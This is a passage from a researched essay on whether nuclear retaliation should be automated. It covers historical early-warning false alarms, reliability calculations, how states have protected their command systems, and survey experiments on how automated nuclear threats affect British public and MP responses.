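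NORAD then added a software check to catch a repeat, and ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the fault came back, the check failed to stop it, and bomber crews started their engines again. A military talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, shows that NORAD formally reported that there was no attack three and a half minutes after the first false reading, but Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 17 minutes. The chip explains the twos, but not the 9,000 missiles on another screen on 28 May or the six on a Pentagon screen on 6 June.

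In this case, Strategic Air Command had a fixed rule that duty officers should alert the bombers on any indication of a missile attack, and they did so twice in four days on false data. The alerts did no harm because crews could switch the engines off again. Afterwards, the command told the officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

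### Sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, had to decide whether the warning was valid.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the probable cause. The satellite on watch was almost 32,000 km up and viewed the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. Near the equinox, however, the sun lined up with the satellite and the missile field, and high clouds could reflect sunlight into the infrared sensor. This explanation is an informed guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union apparently did the next year, when it dedicated another satellite to watching the same fields from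 a different angle.

Petrov judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He decided in under five minutes, largely on a guess, as he told the Washington Post in an interview cited in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001). He became certain only about 23 minutes later, when no missiles had landed, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022).

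A computer had made the first assessment, and the designers of the Soviet satellite system were proud that computers did this work instead of people. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed the protocol. That is true of a computer programmed only with the protocol, but Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm would also be easy to program, as a rule to ignore any attack of fewer than 100 missiles. That rule would have been right in 1983 but wrong in 1979 and 1980, when the screens showed hundreds or thousands. It would also miss a handful of submarine missiles aimed at the capital, the attack that supporters of automation fear most.

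### A real rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) identifies it as a Black Brant XII. The Independent's *How Boris saved the Kremlin* reported at the time that Russian officers said the rocket resembled a military missile in trajectory, size and power.

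The sensors had detected a real rocket, but people misidentified it, perhaps because word of the planned launch had not reached the right officers. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) reports that the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", and that officials soon recognised the mistake and stood down. Forden counts this among the incidents in which warning satellites reassured leaders. Russia's satellites were monitoring the American missile fields and detected no launches.

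### Four rules applied to the four alarms

Whether a machine would have launched depends on the condition its designers had set. The table tries four simple ones.

| Alarm | The warning computer reports an attack | It reports 100 missiles or more | Infrared and radar sensors both detect missiles | Sensors detect nuclear explosions on home soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Launch | Launch | No launch | No launch |
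| June 1980 | Launch | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| September 1983 | Launch | No launch | No launch | No launch |
| January 1995 | Launch | No launch | Possible launch | No launch |

Requiring both kinds of sensor to detect a missile before launching would have prevented a launch in the first three cases. The requirement would help less with a research rocket, which has a hot exhaust and a solid body like any missile, so both sensors could register it as one even when working correctly.

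Waiting for explosions is the safest of the four options, provided that the machine is connected directly to the explosion sensors. On 3 June 1980 the Pentagon's screen falsely showed that 220 missiles had already landed, so a machine that took its data from that screen would have launched.

Anyone who knows the four faults can write a rule that passes this test. The engineers who wrote NORAD's software check after 3 June had also seen the fault, but their check did not stop it when it recurred three days later. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that false indications of a launch could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

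### How near was war?

Accounts differ on how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, but GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Brown told Carter that the November alarm was reassuring on the whole, because people had caught the error. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the same alarms could have gone much worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

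Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers could have mistaken the American precautions for preparations to attack, a question that matters even more when a machine makes that judgment. An official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Specialists disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have launched on warning in 1983, as the popular story that Petrov saved the world assumes. If Soviet forces planned to wait for explosions, the worst likely result was a preliminary order preparing them to retaliate, and several higher command centres would have reviewed the alarm before that order. A former CIA official called the 1995 incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but The Independent doubted within days that anyone had been in real danger.

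The list of cases is also skewed. A false alarm that led to nuclear war would not be on it as a close call, and other cases are missing because of secrecy or poor records. The public learned of the 28 May alarm only in 2012, and before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false messages from its computers, though its staff thought they might occur two or three times a year. Most of the open files are American. On the other hand, near-disasters make good stories, so people tend to exaggerate them. The cases are good evidence of what can go wrong and of how people noticed, but they can't be used to estimate a yearly rate of accidental war.

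### False alarms against missed attacks

Hart and Goldwater called the balance between false alarms and missed attacks a continuing problem. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, treat it as a decision problem. An analyst revises the probability of an attack with every new signal, then weighs the cost of a false alert against the cost of a missed one. A warning that arrives too late for the planned response counts as missed. In its simplest form, the rule is to act when:

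*p × M > (1 − p) × F*

If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, *M* the harm from failing to act if it is, and *F* the harm from acting if it isn't, then acting has a lower expected harm than not acting only when *p* is greater than F ÷ (F + M).

A very small *p* is enough to justify starting bomber engines, because *F* is little more than some fuel. For a nuclear launch, *F* is a nuclear war by mistake. If a state's submarines can still retaliate later, *M* covers only what the state loses by not firing at once. If *F* is 99 times *M*, *p* has to exceed 99 per cent to justify a launch.

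Before further evidence arrives, the probability that an alarm is real is usually far below 99 per cent. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 0.1 per cent a year and serious alarms occur about 2.7 times a year, as they did in 1979 and 1980. Only about one serious alarm in 2,700 would then be real, and further evidence would have to multiply the odds by more than 260,000 to raise the probability to 99 per cent. In a crisis the starting odds are higher, so the same signal justifies more confidence that an attack is real. A machine would therefore need some measure of the political situation as well as good sensors.

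Blum and Paté-Cornell test their model on Pearl Harbor, where analysts misread the radio silence of the Japanese fleet. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers correctly took the lack of satellite and radar detections as a sign that there was no attack. In a war that inference would be weaker, because a sensor that the enemy had jammed or destroyed would also detect nothing.

Repeated false alarms have another cost. Brown worried in 1980 that after enough of them, people would ignore a real one.

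### The effect of a deadline

Suppose that staff take an average of τ minutes to resolve an alarm, and that an open alarm always has the same chance of being settled in the next minute. The share still open *T* minutes after the start is then:

*share unresolved = e^(−T/τ)*

If τ is three minutes, about 4 per cent of alarms are still unresolved after ten minutes, 19 per cent after five and 51 per cent after two. Each three-minute cut in decision time multiplies the unresolved share by about 2.7.

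*T* is the time from the first alarm to the last moment for a launch order, including the time for assessment. In the American timetable worked out earlier, *T* is about 22 minutes in a land-based attack and seven in a 15-minute submarine attack on the silos. The formula gives less than 0.1 per cent for the longer period and about 10 per cent for the shorter one.

The weak point is τ, the average time needed to settle an alarm, which is set at three minutes. That is close to the three and a half minutes NORAD needed on 6 June 1980, and a little shorter than the time Petrov took to reach his judgement or Brown's figure for November 1979. The times to the formal end of the conference, or to the point of certainty, were eight minutes in 1979, 32 and four minutes in June 1980, and 23 minutes in 1983. They average about 17 minutes, and with that value 55 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved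 after ten minutes. These alarms became famous partly because they were hard to settle, so they exaggerate the average. The formula errs in the other direction because it treats an alarm that has lasted five minutes as no harder to settle than a new one, although the easy ones have been settled by then.

Software could greatly reduce τ. A computer can compare a warning display with the sensors behind it in less than a second, and that comparison would have shown that the 1979 and 1980 alarms were false. But a program that only advises people would provide the same benefit. If an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline, a president can consider the circumstances and hold back, whereas an automatic system needs a default. Launching by default would turn every unresolved alarm into a war, while holding fire by default would let an attacker escape retaliation by keeping the evidence ambiguous.

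### Models of accidental war

Mathematical models of this risk go back at least to one that Wallace, Crissey and Sennott published in 1986. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, combine two standard tools. A Poisson process represents false alarms that arrive at random at a steady average rate. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster to the combinations of events that could produce it. A stripped-down version looks like this:

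*mistaken launches per year = alarms per year × chance that an alarm survives each review × chance that leaders then launch*

Baum's summary for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, describes two remedies tested in the model. The United States and Russia could lower their alert level for part of the year, or keep their missile submarines further from each other's borders to give leaders more time. Both reduced the modelled risk of inadvertent war. Baum adds that nobody should adopt them before studying their effect on other risks, including deliberate war.

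The final steps of such a model rest on hardly any data. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) notes how little is public even about the number of conferences. None of the four American threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 led to a missile attack conference. With only four trials, that result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of up to 53 per cent that the next one would. The Poisson assumption that alarms occur independently is also doubtful, because one chip caused three alarms in ten days.

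In a report for RAND, Barrett found that the United States appeared to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent war. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* warns that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

### How reliable the machine would have to be

A break-even calculation avoids the need to know the present risk of accidents. The figures here are purely illustrative. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a deliberate attack, *r* the fraction of it that automatic retaliation would deter, and *f* the yearly chance that the machine fires by mistake. The machine reduces the total risk only if:

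*f < r × p*

If *p* is 0.1 per cent a year and the machine halves it, *f* must be less than 0.05 per cent a year, or one mistaken launch in 2,000 years.

Showing that a system's yearly failure rate is below 0.05 per cent, or one failure in 2,000 years, takes much longer than 2,000 years. If a system runs for *n* years without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its yearly failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it holds because e^(−3) is about 5 per cent. Getting below 0.05 per cent therefore requires about 6,000 system-years without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 9,500.

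Engineers could try to save time by running 100 copies of the system for 60 years, but identical copies share the same faults and so don't provide independent evidence. Engineers could also simulate thousands of years in an afternoon, but the simulation would test only the faults that somebody had thought of. Testing can itself cause false alarms. Test data set off the one in November 1979, and the one on 6 June 1980 came while NORAD was trying to reproduce a fault.

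The calculation rests on several assumptions, and changing them moves the threshold:

- It treats a war by mistake as no worse than a deliberate one.
- It assumes that people never launch by mistake. If the present system has its own yearly risk of that, and the machine would remove it, *f* can be higher by the same amount.
- It assumes that the enemy believes in the machine. For a state whose retaliation is already nearly certain, *r* may be far below a half. At 5 per cent, the limit falls to one mistake in 20,000 years, and the proof takes 60,000.
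- It assumes constant rates, although both kinds of war are more likely in a crisis.

Humans have not met this standard of proof either. The United States has had missile-warning radars for about 65 years without a mistaken launch. By the rule of three, this shows only that the yearly chance of one is below about 5 per cent, and that bound doesn't account for the fact that only survivors can make the estimate.

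### What stricter conditions would buy

The 6,000-year figure applies to a machine tested as a single unit. If the machine needs two separate sensor networks to agree, engineers can measure each network's error rate within decades and multiply the two rates. Suppose the satellites and the radars each falsely report a mass attack once in ten years, and each false report lasts ten minutes. If the errors are independent, they will overlap about once in 2.6 million years, far less often than the break-even rate.

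Independence between the satellites and the radars is the hardest condition to meet. If only one in 200 of the satellites' false attacks has a cause that also affects the radars, the joint rate is already one in 2,000 years, and the machine no longer reduces the risk. The historical alarms include such causes. In 1979 and 1980 the false data came from equipment downstream of all the sensors, and in 1995 there was a real rocket to detect. An enemy or a third party could also try to deceive both networks at once. Better sensors would make each network's own errors rarer but would not remove these shared causes.

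A stricter condition also makes a missed attack more likely. If each network is out of action 1 per cent of the time, a machine that needs both will fail to respond to about 2 per cent of real attacks, even if the enemy doesn't try to blind it. Making the machine wait for nuclear explosions removes most of the false alarms in this section, but its explosion sensors and communication links then have to survive the opening strikes.

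## How states have responded to threats against their command systems

Several nuclear states have feared that their leaders, sensors or communication links would not survive the opening strikes of a war, and some have changed who can launch as a result. An attack on a command system can leave the leader less time to decide, because detection comes later or staff don't know which data to trust. It can also prevent a launch order from reaching the forces, because the leader is dead or the links are down. Faster assessment helps with the first problem but not the second, which requires another person who can give the order or another way to send it.

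| Attack | Effect on the time to decide | Effect on sending an order |
|---|---|---|
| Strike on leaders | None, if they survive | Nobody can give the order, unless others hold authority |
| Cyber intrusion into warning data | Less time, because staff must find out what is true | None |
| Cyber intrusion into communications | None | The order may not arrive |
| Attack on warning satellites | Less time, because detection has to wait for radar | None |
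| Attack on communications satellites | None | The order depends on backup links |
| Conventional strike on shared radars or transmitters | Less time if radars are lost | Fewer links if transmitters are lost |

### Lost time and lost orders

Losing warning satellites is the clearest example of how damage to a command system can shorten decision time. In the American timetable given earlier, radar detects an attack by land-based missiles at about minute ten. If nobody had been alerted before then, assessing the attack would take three minutes, reaching the president two and briefing him one, so he would start deciding at minute 16. The order to launch the silo missiles must come by minute 23, which would leave him seven minutes instead of ten, with only one kind of sensor to rely on. In practice, an attack on the satellites would itself be a warning, so the president might already be on the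 line when radar detected the missiles.

China destroyed a satellite in a test in 2007, and India did the same in 2019. Both satellites were in low orbits, while most warning satellites are much higher.

*Introduction*, the opening essay of a 2026 roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, describes how a cyber intruder could in principle disconnect nuclear forces from their commanders or corrupt the information that passes between them. It also notes that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. Neither country has nuclear weapons, so those operations are evidence that states use such tools in real attacks, but they provide little evidence about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, which researchers have studied mostly in war games.

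Some of the most dangerous attacks could come in a war that neither side meant to make nuclear. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, studies this problem, which he calls entanglement. The Carnegie Endowment defines the term to cover missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems.

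*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives four reasons why the risk to command systems is growing. Non-nuclear weapons have become better at hitting them. The United States, and probably Russia and China, increasingly use the same equipment for nuclear and conventional operations. The United States cut back on spare links after the Cold War to save money. And all three countries plan to attack each other's command systems in a conventional war.

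Acton uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike that is meant to win the conventional battle but also weakens the enemy's nuclear command system. NATO has few troops in the Baltic states, for example, so it would have to rush in reinforcements if Russia invaded. To gain time, the United States would probably strike targets deep inside Russia, including command systems. Russia would also have to rely on its early-warning satellites to detect American non-nuclear hypersonic gliders, which would give the United States a conventional reason to attack satellites that also warn Moscow of a nuclear attack.

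The victim of such a strike might mistake it for the start of a nuclear war, a danger that Acton (2018) calls "misinterpreted warning" in *Escalation Through Entanglement*. An automated launch system could make this worse if silence from the capital were one of its conditions for launch, because a conventional attack on a shared transmitter would meet that condition.

The United States has tried to deter non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command system by raising the possibility of a nuclear response in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. Acton thinks an enemy might dismiss this threat as bluster because it is disproportionate. He would start by making a senior official responsible for the problem, so that planners know which targets are dangerous to hit. He would also seek a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude when politics allow.

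According to *Introduction*, threatened states are likely to adopt launch on warning, put more emphasis on striking first, or give commanders advance authority. It does not list automated launch as a likely response.

### American commanders and American rockets

Eisenhower's advance instructions to his commanders, described earlier, covered cases where they had too little time to consult him or could not reach him. According to Burr, he began by covering nuclear weapons for air defence in the mid-1950s, then extended the instructions to other kinds of attack.

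A declassified passage in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* sets two conditions for the commander of the bomber and missile force to act. A nuclear attack on the United States must actually have occurred, confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and the commander must be unable to communicate with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The actions he could then take are still secret. A dead man's switch would have much the same conditions, except that here a general had to judge whether they were met.

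Commanders who are given authority to use nuclear weapons can pass it further down the chain of command. Eisenhower said in 1958 that delegating it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he did not want, for instance, the head of the Seventh Army in Europe to have it without his specific approval, according to the National Security Archive. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Pentagon at the time, later wrote that the U.S. commander in the Pacific had passed his authority on to his subordinates. The commander's headquarters in Hawaii regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day, and the subordinates regularly lost contact with Hawaii.

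By 1964 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. They provided for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The plan applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever of the two countries was responsible. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, published the record of an October 1968 meeting where President Lyndon Johnson's advisers asked him to change this. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said, "This was dangerous." Under the new instructions, commanders could make a limited response against the country responsible, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

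Furtherance is the closest American precedent for Lowther and McGiffin's idea of choosing the response beforehand. People would have carried it out, but the plan left them little to decide. The chosen response was badly wrong for some of the situations it covered, yet the plan stayed in force for years. Secrecy probably helped it last, since even analysts writing top-secret studies of the command system's weaknesses could not freely discuss predelegation.

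The emergency rockets were a purely technical solution to the risk that an attack order would not reach the forces meant to carry it out. The Air Force replaced the nuclear warheads on a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri with radio transmitters. After launch, the transmitters would broadcast a prerecorded attack order to every bomber and missile crew within their line of sight, for up to 30 minutes according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System*. Development began in 1961, and an interim version on smaller rockets entered service in Nebraska in 1963, according to Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System*. The Minuteman version followed in 1967 and remained in service until 1991, by which time secure satellites had made it unnecessary.

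These rockets replaced broken links without changing who made the decision. They were no help if everyone with authority was dead, but predelegation covered that case. Blair wrote that President Bill Clinton quietly rolled back predelegation in about 1993, but in 2012 Burr found no public record of whether some form of it survived.

### Perimeter's fear and its officers

The Soviet Union also built rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but it connected them to a partly automatic system, Perimeter. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on accounts from people who worked on the system, describes three conditions for a launch: the leadership had to switch Perimeter on in a crisis, the system had to lose contact with the leadership, and its sensors had to detect nuclear explosions. A few duty officers in a deep bunker would then launch the command rockets. Soviet planners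 had considered a version without the officers and rejected it. How free the officers were to refuse is unclear, since their orders were to launch if the conditions were met.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared a decapitation strike, which would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Short missile flight times made such a strike easier. American submarines could hit Moscow within minutes, and Soviet leaders feared that the Pershing II missiles that reached West Germany in 1983 could do the same, though work on Perimeter had begun in the 1970s. Perimeter was designed to respond after incoming missiles exploded, not before they landed. The best-known case of automation was therefore meant to allow retaliation if no order came through, and according to its officers, it let leaders take more time over a doubtful warning.

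### India and Pakistan: minutes apart

If short flight times were enough to make states automate, India and Pakistan should have been among the first. A ballistic missile can fly between their capitals in under seven minutes. In a submarine attack on the United States, the steps before the president's decision take about that long. Even with sensors and staff as good as America's, an Indian or Pakistani leader would have almost no time to decide and none to launch missiles.

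Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have automated its retaliation. Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that every nuclear state eventually gives the people who hold its weapons the physical ability to use them, but that states differ in when they do so. In peacetime, Pakistan keeps its weapons under tight central control, with their components stored separately. Narang expects that if the Indian army mobilises, Pakistan will quickly assemble its Nasr missiles, short-range weapons for use against advancing troops, and prepare to move them towards the battlefield. Their crews might then be able to fire without a code from higher command.

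The fear behind this is that India would cut Pakistan's communications while winning a conventional war, and a retired commander of India's nuclear forces has suggested that India would try to do so. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that at least this part of the force must be able to fire if communications fail. Narang points out that Pakistan might then have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a battery would have to judge whether the state was about to fall.

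India at first planned to keep central control until after suffering a nuclear attack. Narang finds the more recent signs ambiguous. India might release its land-based missiles earlier, to strike Pakistan's long-range weapons first, and its submarine crews may be able to launch as soon as they sail.

China is an even clearer case of a state that did not try to launch before an incoming strike landed. For decades it stored its warheads separately from its missiles, and it reportedly trained its crews to assemble and fire them after a nuclear strike. This required communications that could survive the strike and a willingness to risk being unable to retaliate. China's recent move towards launch on warning came after it acquired better sensors.

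The South Asian comparison is an imperfect test, because neither India nor Pakistan has the network of warning satellites that a fast automatic system would need. Short flight times might have a stronger effect on a state with good sensors. Still, the comparison counts against the claim that a short enough missile flight time forces a state to automate. When a leader can't respond in time, the state may instead rely on some of its weapons surviving the attack.

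### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea has more reason than most states to fear a decapitation strike. South Korea openly plans precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and leadership, under a concept called Kill Chain and a companion plan for massive retaliation. Kim Jong Un alone can order a nuclear strike, and his communications are probably poor. Narang mentions rumours that the command system once depended on the mobile phone network.

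In *Command and Control in North Korea*, Narang and Panda (2017) reasoned that Kim's wartime system was probably "fail-deadly", meaning the weapons would be launched if something went wrong at the top of the chain of command. Field commanders would be physically able to fire and might have to guess whether Kim was still alive. Narang and Panda also thought North Korea was unlikely to publish a nuclear doctrine, because it benefited from ambiguity.

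In September 2022 North Korea published a new law providing that, if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, reads this as a warning that killing the leadership would not prevent a nuclear response.

The North Korean law sets a very loose condition. It requires only that an attack put the command system in danger, even if the attack is not nuclear and Kim is still alive, whereas Perimeter required nuclear explosions and silence from the leadership. Panda concluded in 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy* that the United States and South Korea should not expect to escape retaliation by cutting Kim off from his forces with cyberattacks or conventional weapons.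 But the allies would probably jam North Korean communications at the start of any war for ordinary military reasons. That would be an incidental attack in Acton's sense, and it could meet the law's condition.

"Automatically" does not have to mean a machine. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by a website that specialises in North Korea, compares five ways in which Kim could make sure that an order got out:

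- Under an automatic model, he would prepare or record an order in advance, for commanders to carry out if he was lost.
- Under devolution, a named successor would take over.
- Under delegation, he would give the order himself and let officers settle the details.
- Under predelegation, commanders could decide to launch if they lost contact with him.
- A hybrid would allow this only for short-range battlefield weapons.

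The article places North Korea's 2022 law closest to the automatic model. People would still be involved, because another clause requires a nuclear command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from the decision to its execution. They would probably transmit a ready-made order without reviewing it. The arrangement suits a ruler who replaces his generals often and can't name an heir without creating a rival. But an enemy who doubts that the order would get through has a strong reason to target Kim, and if Kim shares that doubt, he may want to fire early.

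### The constitution and the headlines

On 28 February 2026 an Israeli strike in Tehran, part of a joint operation with the United States, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. North Korea's parliament revised the constitution in March, and South Korea's unification ministry released the text in early May. On 9 May *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) repeated a Telegraph report that the constitution now required a nuclear strike if a foreign enemy assassinated Kim Jong Un. Many other outlets carried the same story.

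The constitution's article on nuclear command is much milder than the automatic strike in the headlines, which seems to come from the nuclear law. Article 89 of the constitution gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation, in the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). eKantipur's *North Korea threatens nuclear attack if Kim is killed* (2026) attributes the automatic strike to a revised Article 3 of the nuclear law, as cited by South Korea's intelligence service. The wording is nearly the same as in 2022. The Korea Times' *N. Korea dials down hostility toward Seoul in revised constitution* (2026) covered the service's briefing to parliament on the constitution, but it focused on the milder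 language about the South and did not mention automatic launch.

Specialists disagree about how much Article 89 changed. 38 North's *Quick Take* judges it very likely that the article only makes public what North Korea had long planned for a war or a decapitation strike. The Institute for the Study of War calls it the first North Korean mention of nuclear delegation and thinks it may be a step towards a less centralised system. South Korean experts quoted by Huh (2026) in *North Korea's new constitution deepens split with Seoul* emphasise that Kim alone has authority over nuclear weapons.

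The word "may" allows all three readings. Kim keeps sole authority until he chooses to share it, and outsiders don't know whether he has. *Quick Take* adds that the 2022 law already provided for devolved authority, but 38 North's own analysis at the time found nothing in it that passed authority to a successor. The quoted wording fits the earlier analysis better, because carrying out a prepared order is different from having the authority to decide. Formal delegation therefore looks new, even if the practice is old. The two texts could also work together, with Kim delegating if he has time and the prepared plan taking effect if he doesn't.

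Khamenei's death may plausibly explain the publicity, but not the automatic strike provision, which had been in the law for more than three years. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, told eKantipur that the policy may well have existed before, and that North Korea took the events in Iran as a warning. It is harder to say whether those events prompted Article 89. Parliament met less than a month after the killing, and the published constitution probably combines amendments from several sessions since 2021.

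North Korea also had a reason to delegate authority that was unrelated to Iran. In February 2026 it presented 50 new launchers for short-range rockets that can carry nuclear warheads. The political scientist Robert Kelly argues that such weapons could be useless in a war if their crews had to wait for orders from an isolated Pyongyang. Pakistan faces the same pressure to give frontline officers authority over its Nasr missiles.

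### What so few cases can show

India and Pakistan are evidence that very short flight times do not always lead to automation, and Perimeter shows that a government may automate part of its retaliation if it is frightened enough. These cases also suggest that the response depends on the kind of threat. The United States and China responded to the shortage of time with better sensors and the option to launch on warning. Fear that orders would be lost led to predelegation, backup rockets, Perimeter and North Korea's prepared plan. As far as anyone knows, each of these still involves people at some point.

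These cases can't be used to estimate the probability that a state that fears for its command system will automate retaliation, because there are only nine nuclear states and they have watched and copied one another. The early cases also provide little evidence that states prefer people to machines, since no computer could have done the job when Eisenhower gave authority to generals. Perimeter is the only well-described case in which designers considered a more automatic version and rejected it.

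Outsiders also rely on comparisons with other countries where evidence is missing. Narang and Panda based much of their picture of North Korea on Pakistan. *The Rorschach Test of New Nuclear Powers*, a reply to them in War on the Rocks, objects that analysts choose the analogy that matches their own expertise. An analyst who starts from the Soviet Union will more easily interpret North Korea's 2022 law as providing for a dead hand.

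The absence of any known fully automatic system today is weak evidence that none exists, because governments choose what to publish for its effect on enemies and may hide what they build for a long time. The Soviet Union built Perimeter and hid it, and North Korea announced an automatic strike policy that nobody can check. Eisenhower authorised predelegation in 1957, but historians first mentioned it in print in about 1983, and the main documents came out only in 1998 and 2001.

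## Survey experiments on automated threats and trust in machine advice

There are too few historical cases to show whether an automated threat would change an enemy's mind, or whether people would still question a machine's advice. Researchers have therefore studied both questions with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign participants to read slightly different versions of a story about an invented crisis. If the groups give different answers, the change in wording is the likely cause.

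### The Estonia scenario

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment theory described earlier, that a leader can make a threat more believable by automating it. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they couldn't fit the theory to the results.

The story takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. Participants read one of two endings:

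- In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military.
- In the automated version, Putin has also announced that the response is completely automated. Russian AI systems would launch a weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The agencies confirm the order and add that the system is on.

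Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said whether they would support Britain in crossing it. They also estimated the chance of a mistaken Russian launch if NATO did not cross it.

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024. For the February survey, they removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. This made the two versions more alike and any effect harder to detect. In October 2024, they used the February wording to survey 117 Members of Parliament. Because there were so few participants, they showed each MP both versions in random order.

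*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a vaguer threat that participants read before the explicit ones. In that threat, Putin warned NATO not to attack his forces in Estonia but did not mention nuclear weapons.

### How the public and the MPs answered

In the 2023 survey, automation raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also made participants less willing to cross Putin's red line. Twenty per cent strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the non-automated version, though between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it. Participants also thought a mistaken launch was over 13 percentage points more likely under automation. That perceived risk might discourage a government from building such a system, but it might also frighten the other side into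 giving way.

Some of the effects Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted did not appear. Compared with the same threat from Putin alone, the automated threat did not make people see Russia as significantly more dangerous, or increase their support for military spending or for keeping British nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz think any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed these answers close to the end of the scale. If that is right, a leader who has decided to make a nuclear threat loses little more politically by automating it, at least with the threatened country's public.

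Most of the results replicated in 2024, including the higher estimate of nuclear use. The effect on willingness to cross the line was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. The change may be due to chance, or the blunt sentence about a computer making the final decision may have caused some of the effect in 2023.

The MPs responded differently. These are their average answers:

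| Question | Vague threat | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of a mistaken launch | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not make the MPs significantly more convinced that Russia would use a nuclear weapon, on purpose or by mistake. But support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a net change of ten or eleven people in a group of 117. On the full seven-point scale, automation moved the average by only 0.18 of a point. The p-value for that shift (the probability of a difference at least this large if automation had no effect) was about 0.04. It appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it, putting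 it above the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance.

Making the threat explicit changed the MPs' average more than automating it did, by 0.39 of a point. Among the public in 2023, 35 per cent thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague threat, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat that involved no automation.

Oddly, the MPs were more willing to give way to the automated threat even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and so chose the safer course. Or they may have thought that they could justify a retreat to voters more easily by blaming an unprecedented machine. If so, the machine would help the aggressor partly by giving the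 other side an excuse to back down.

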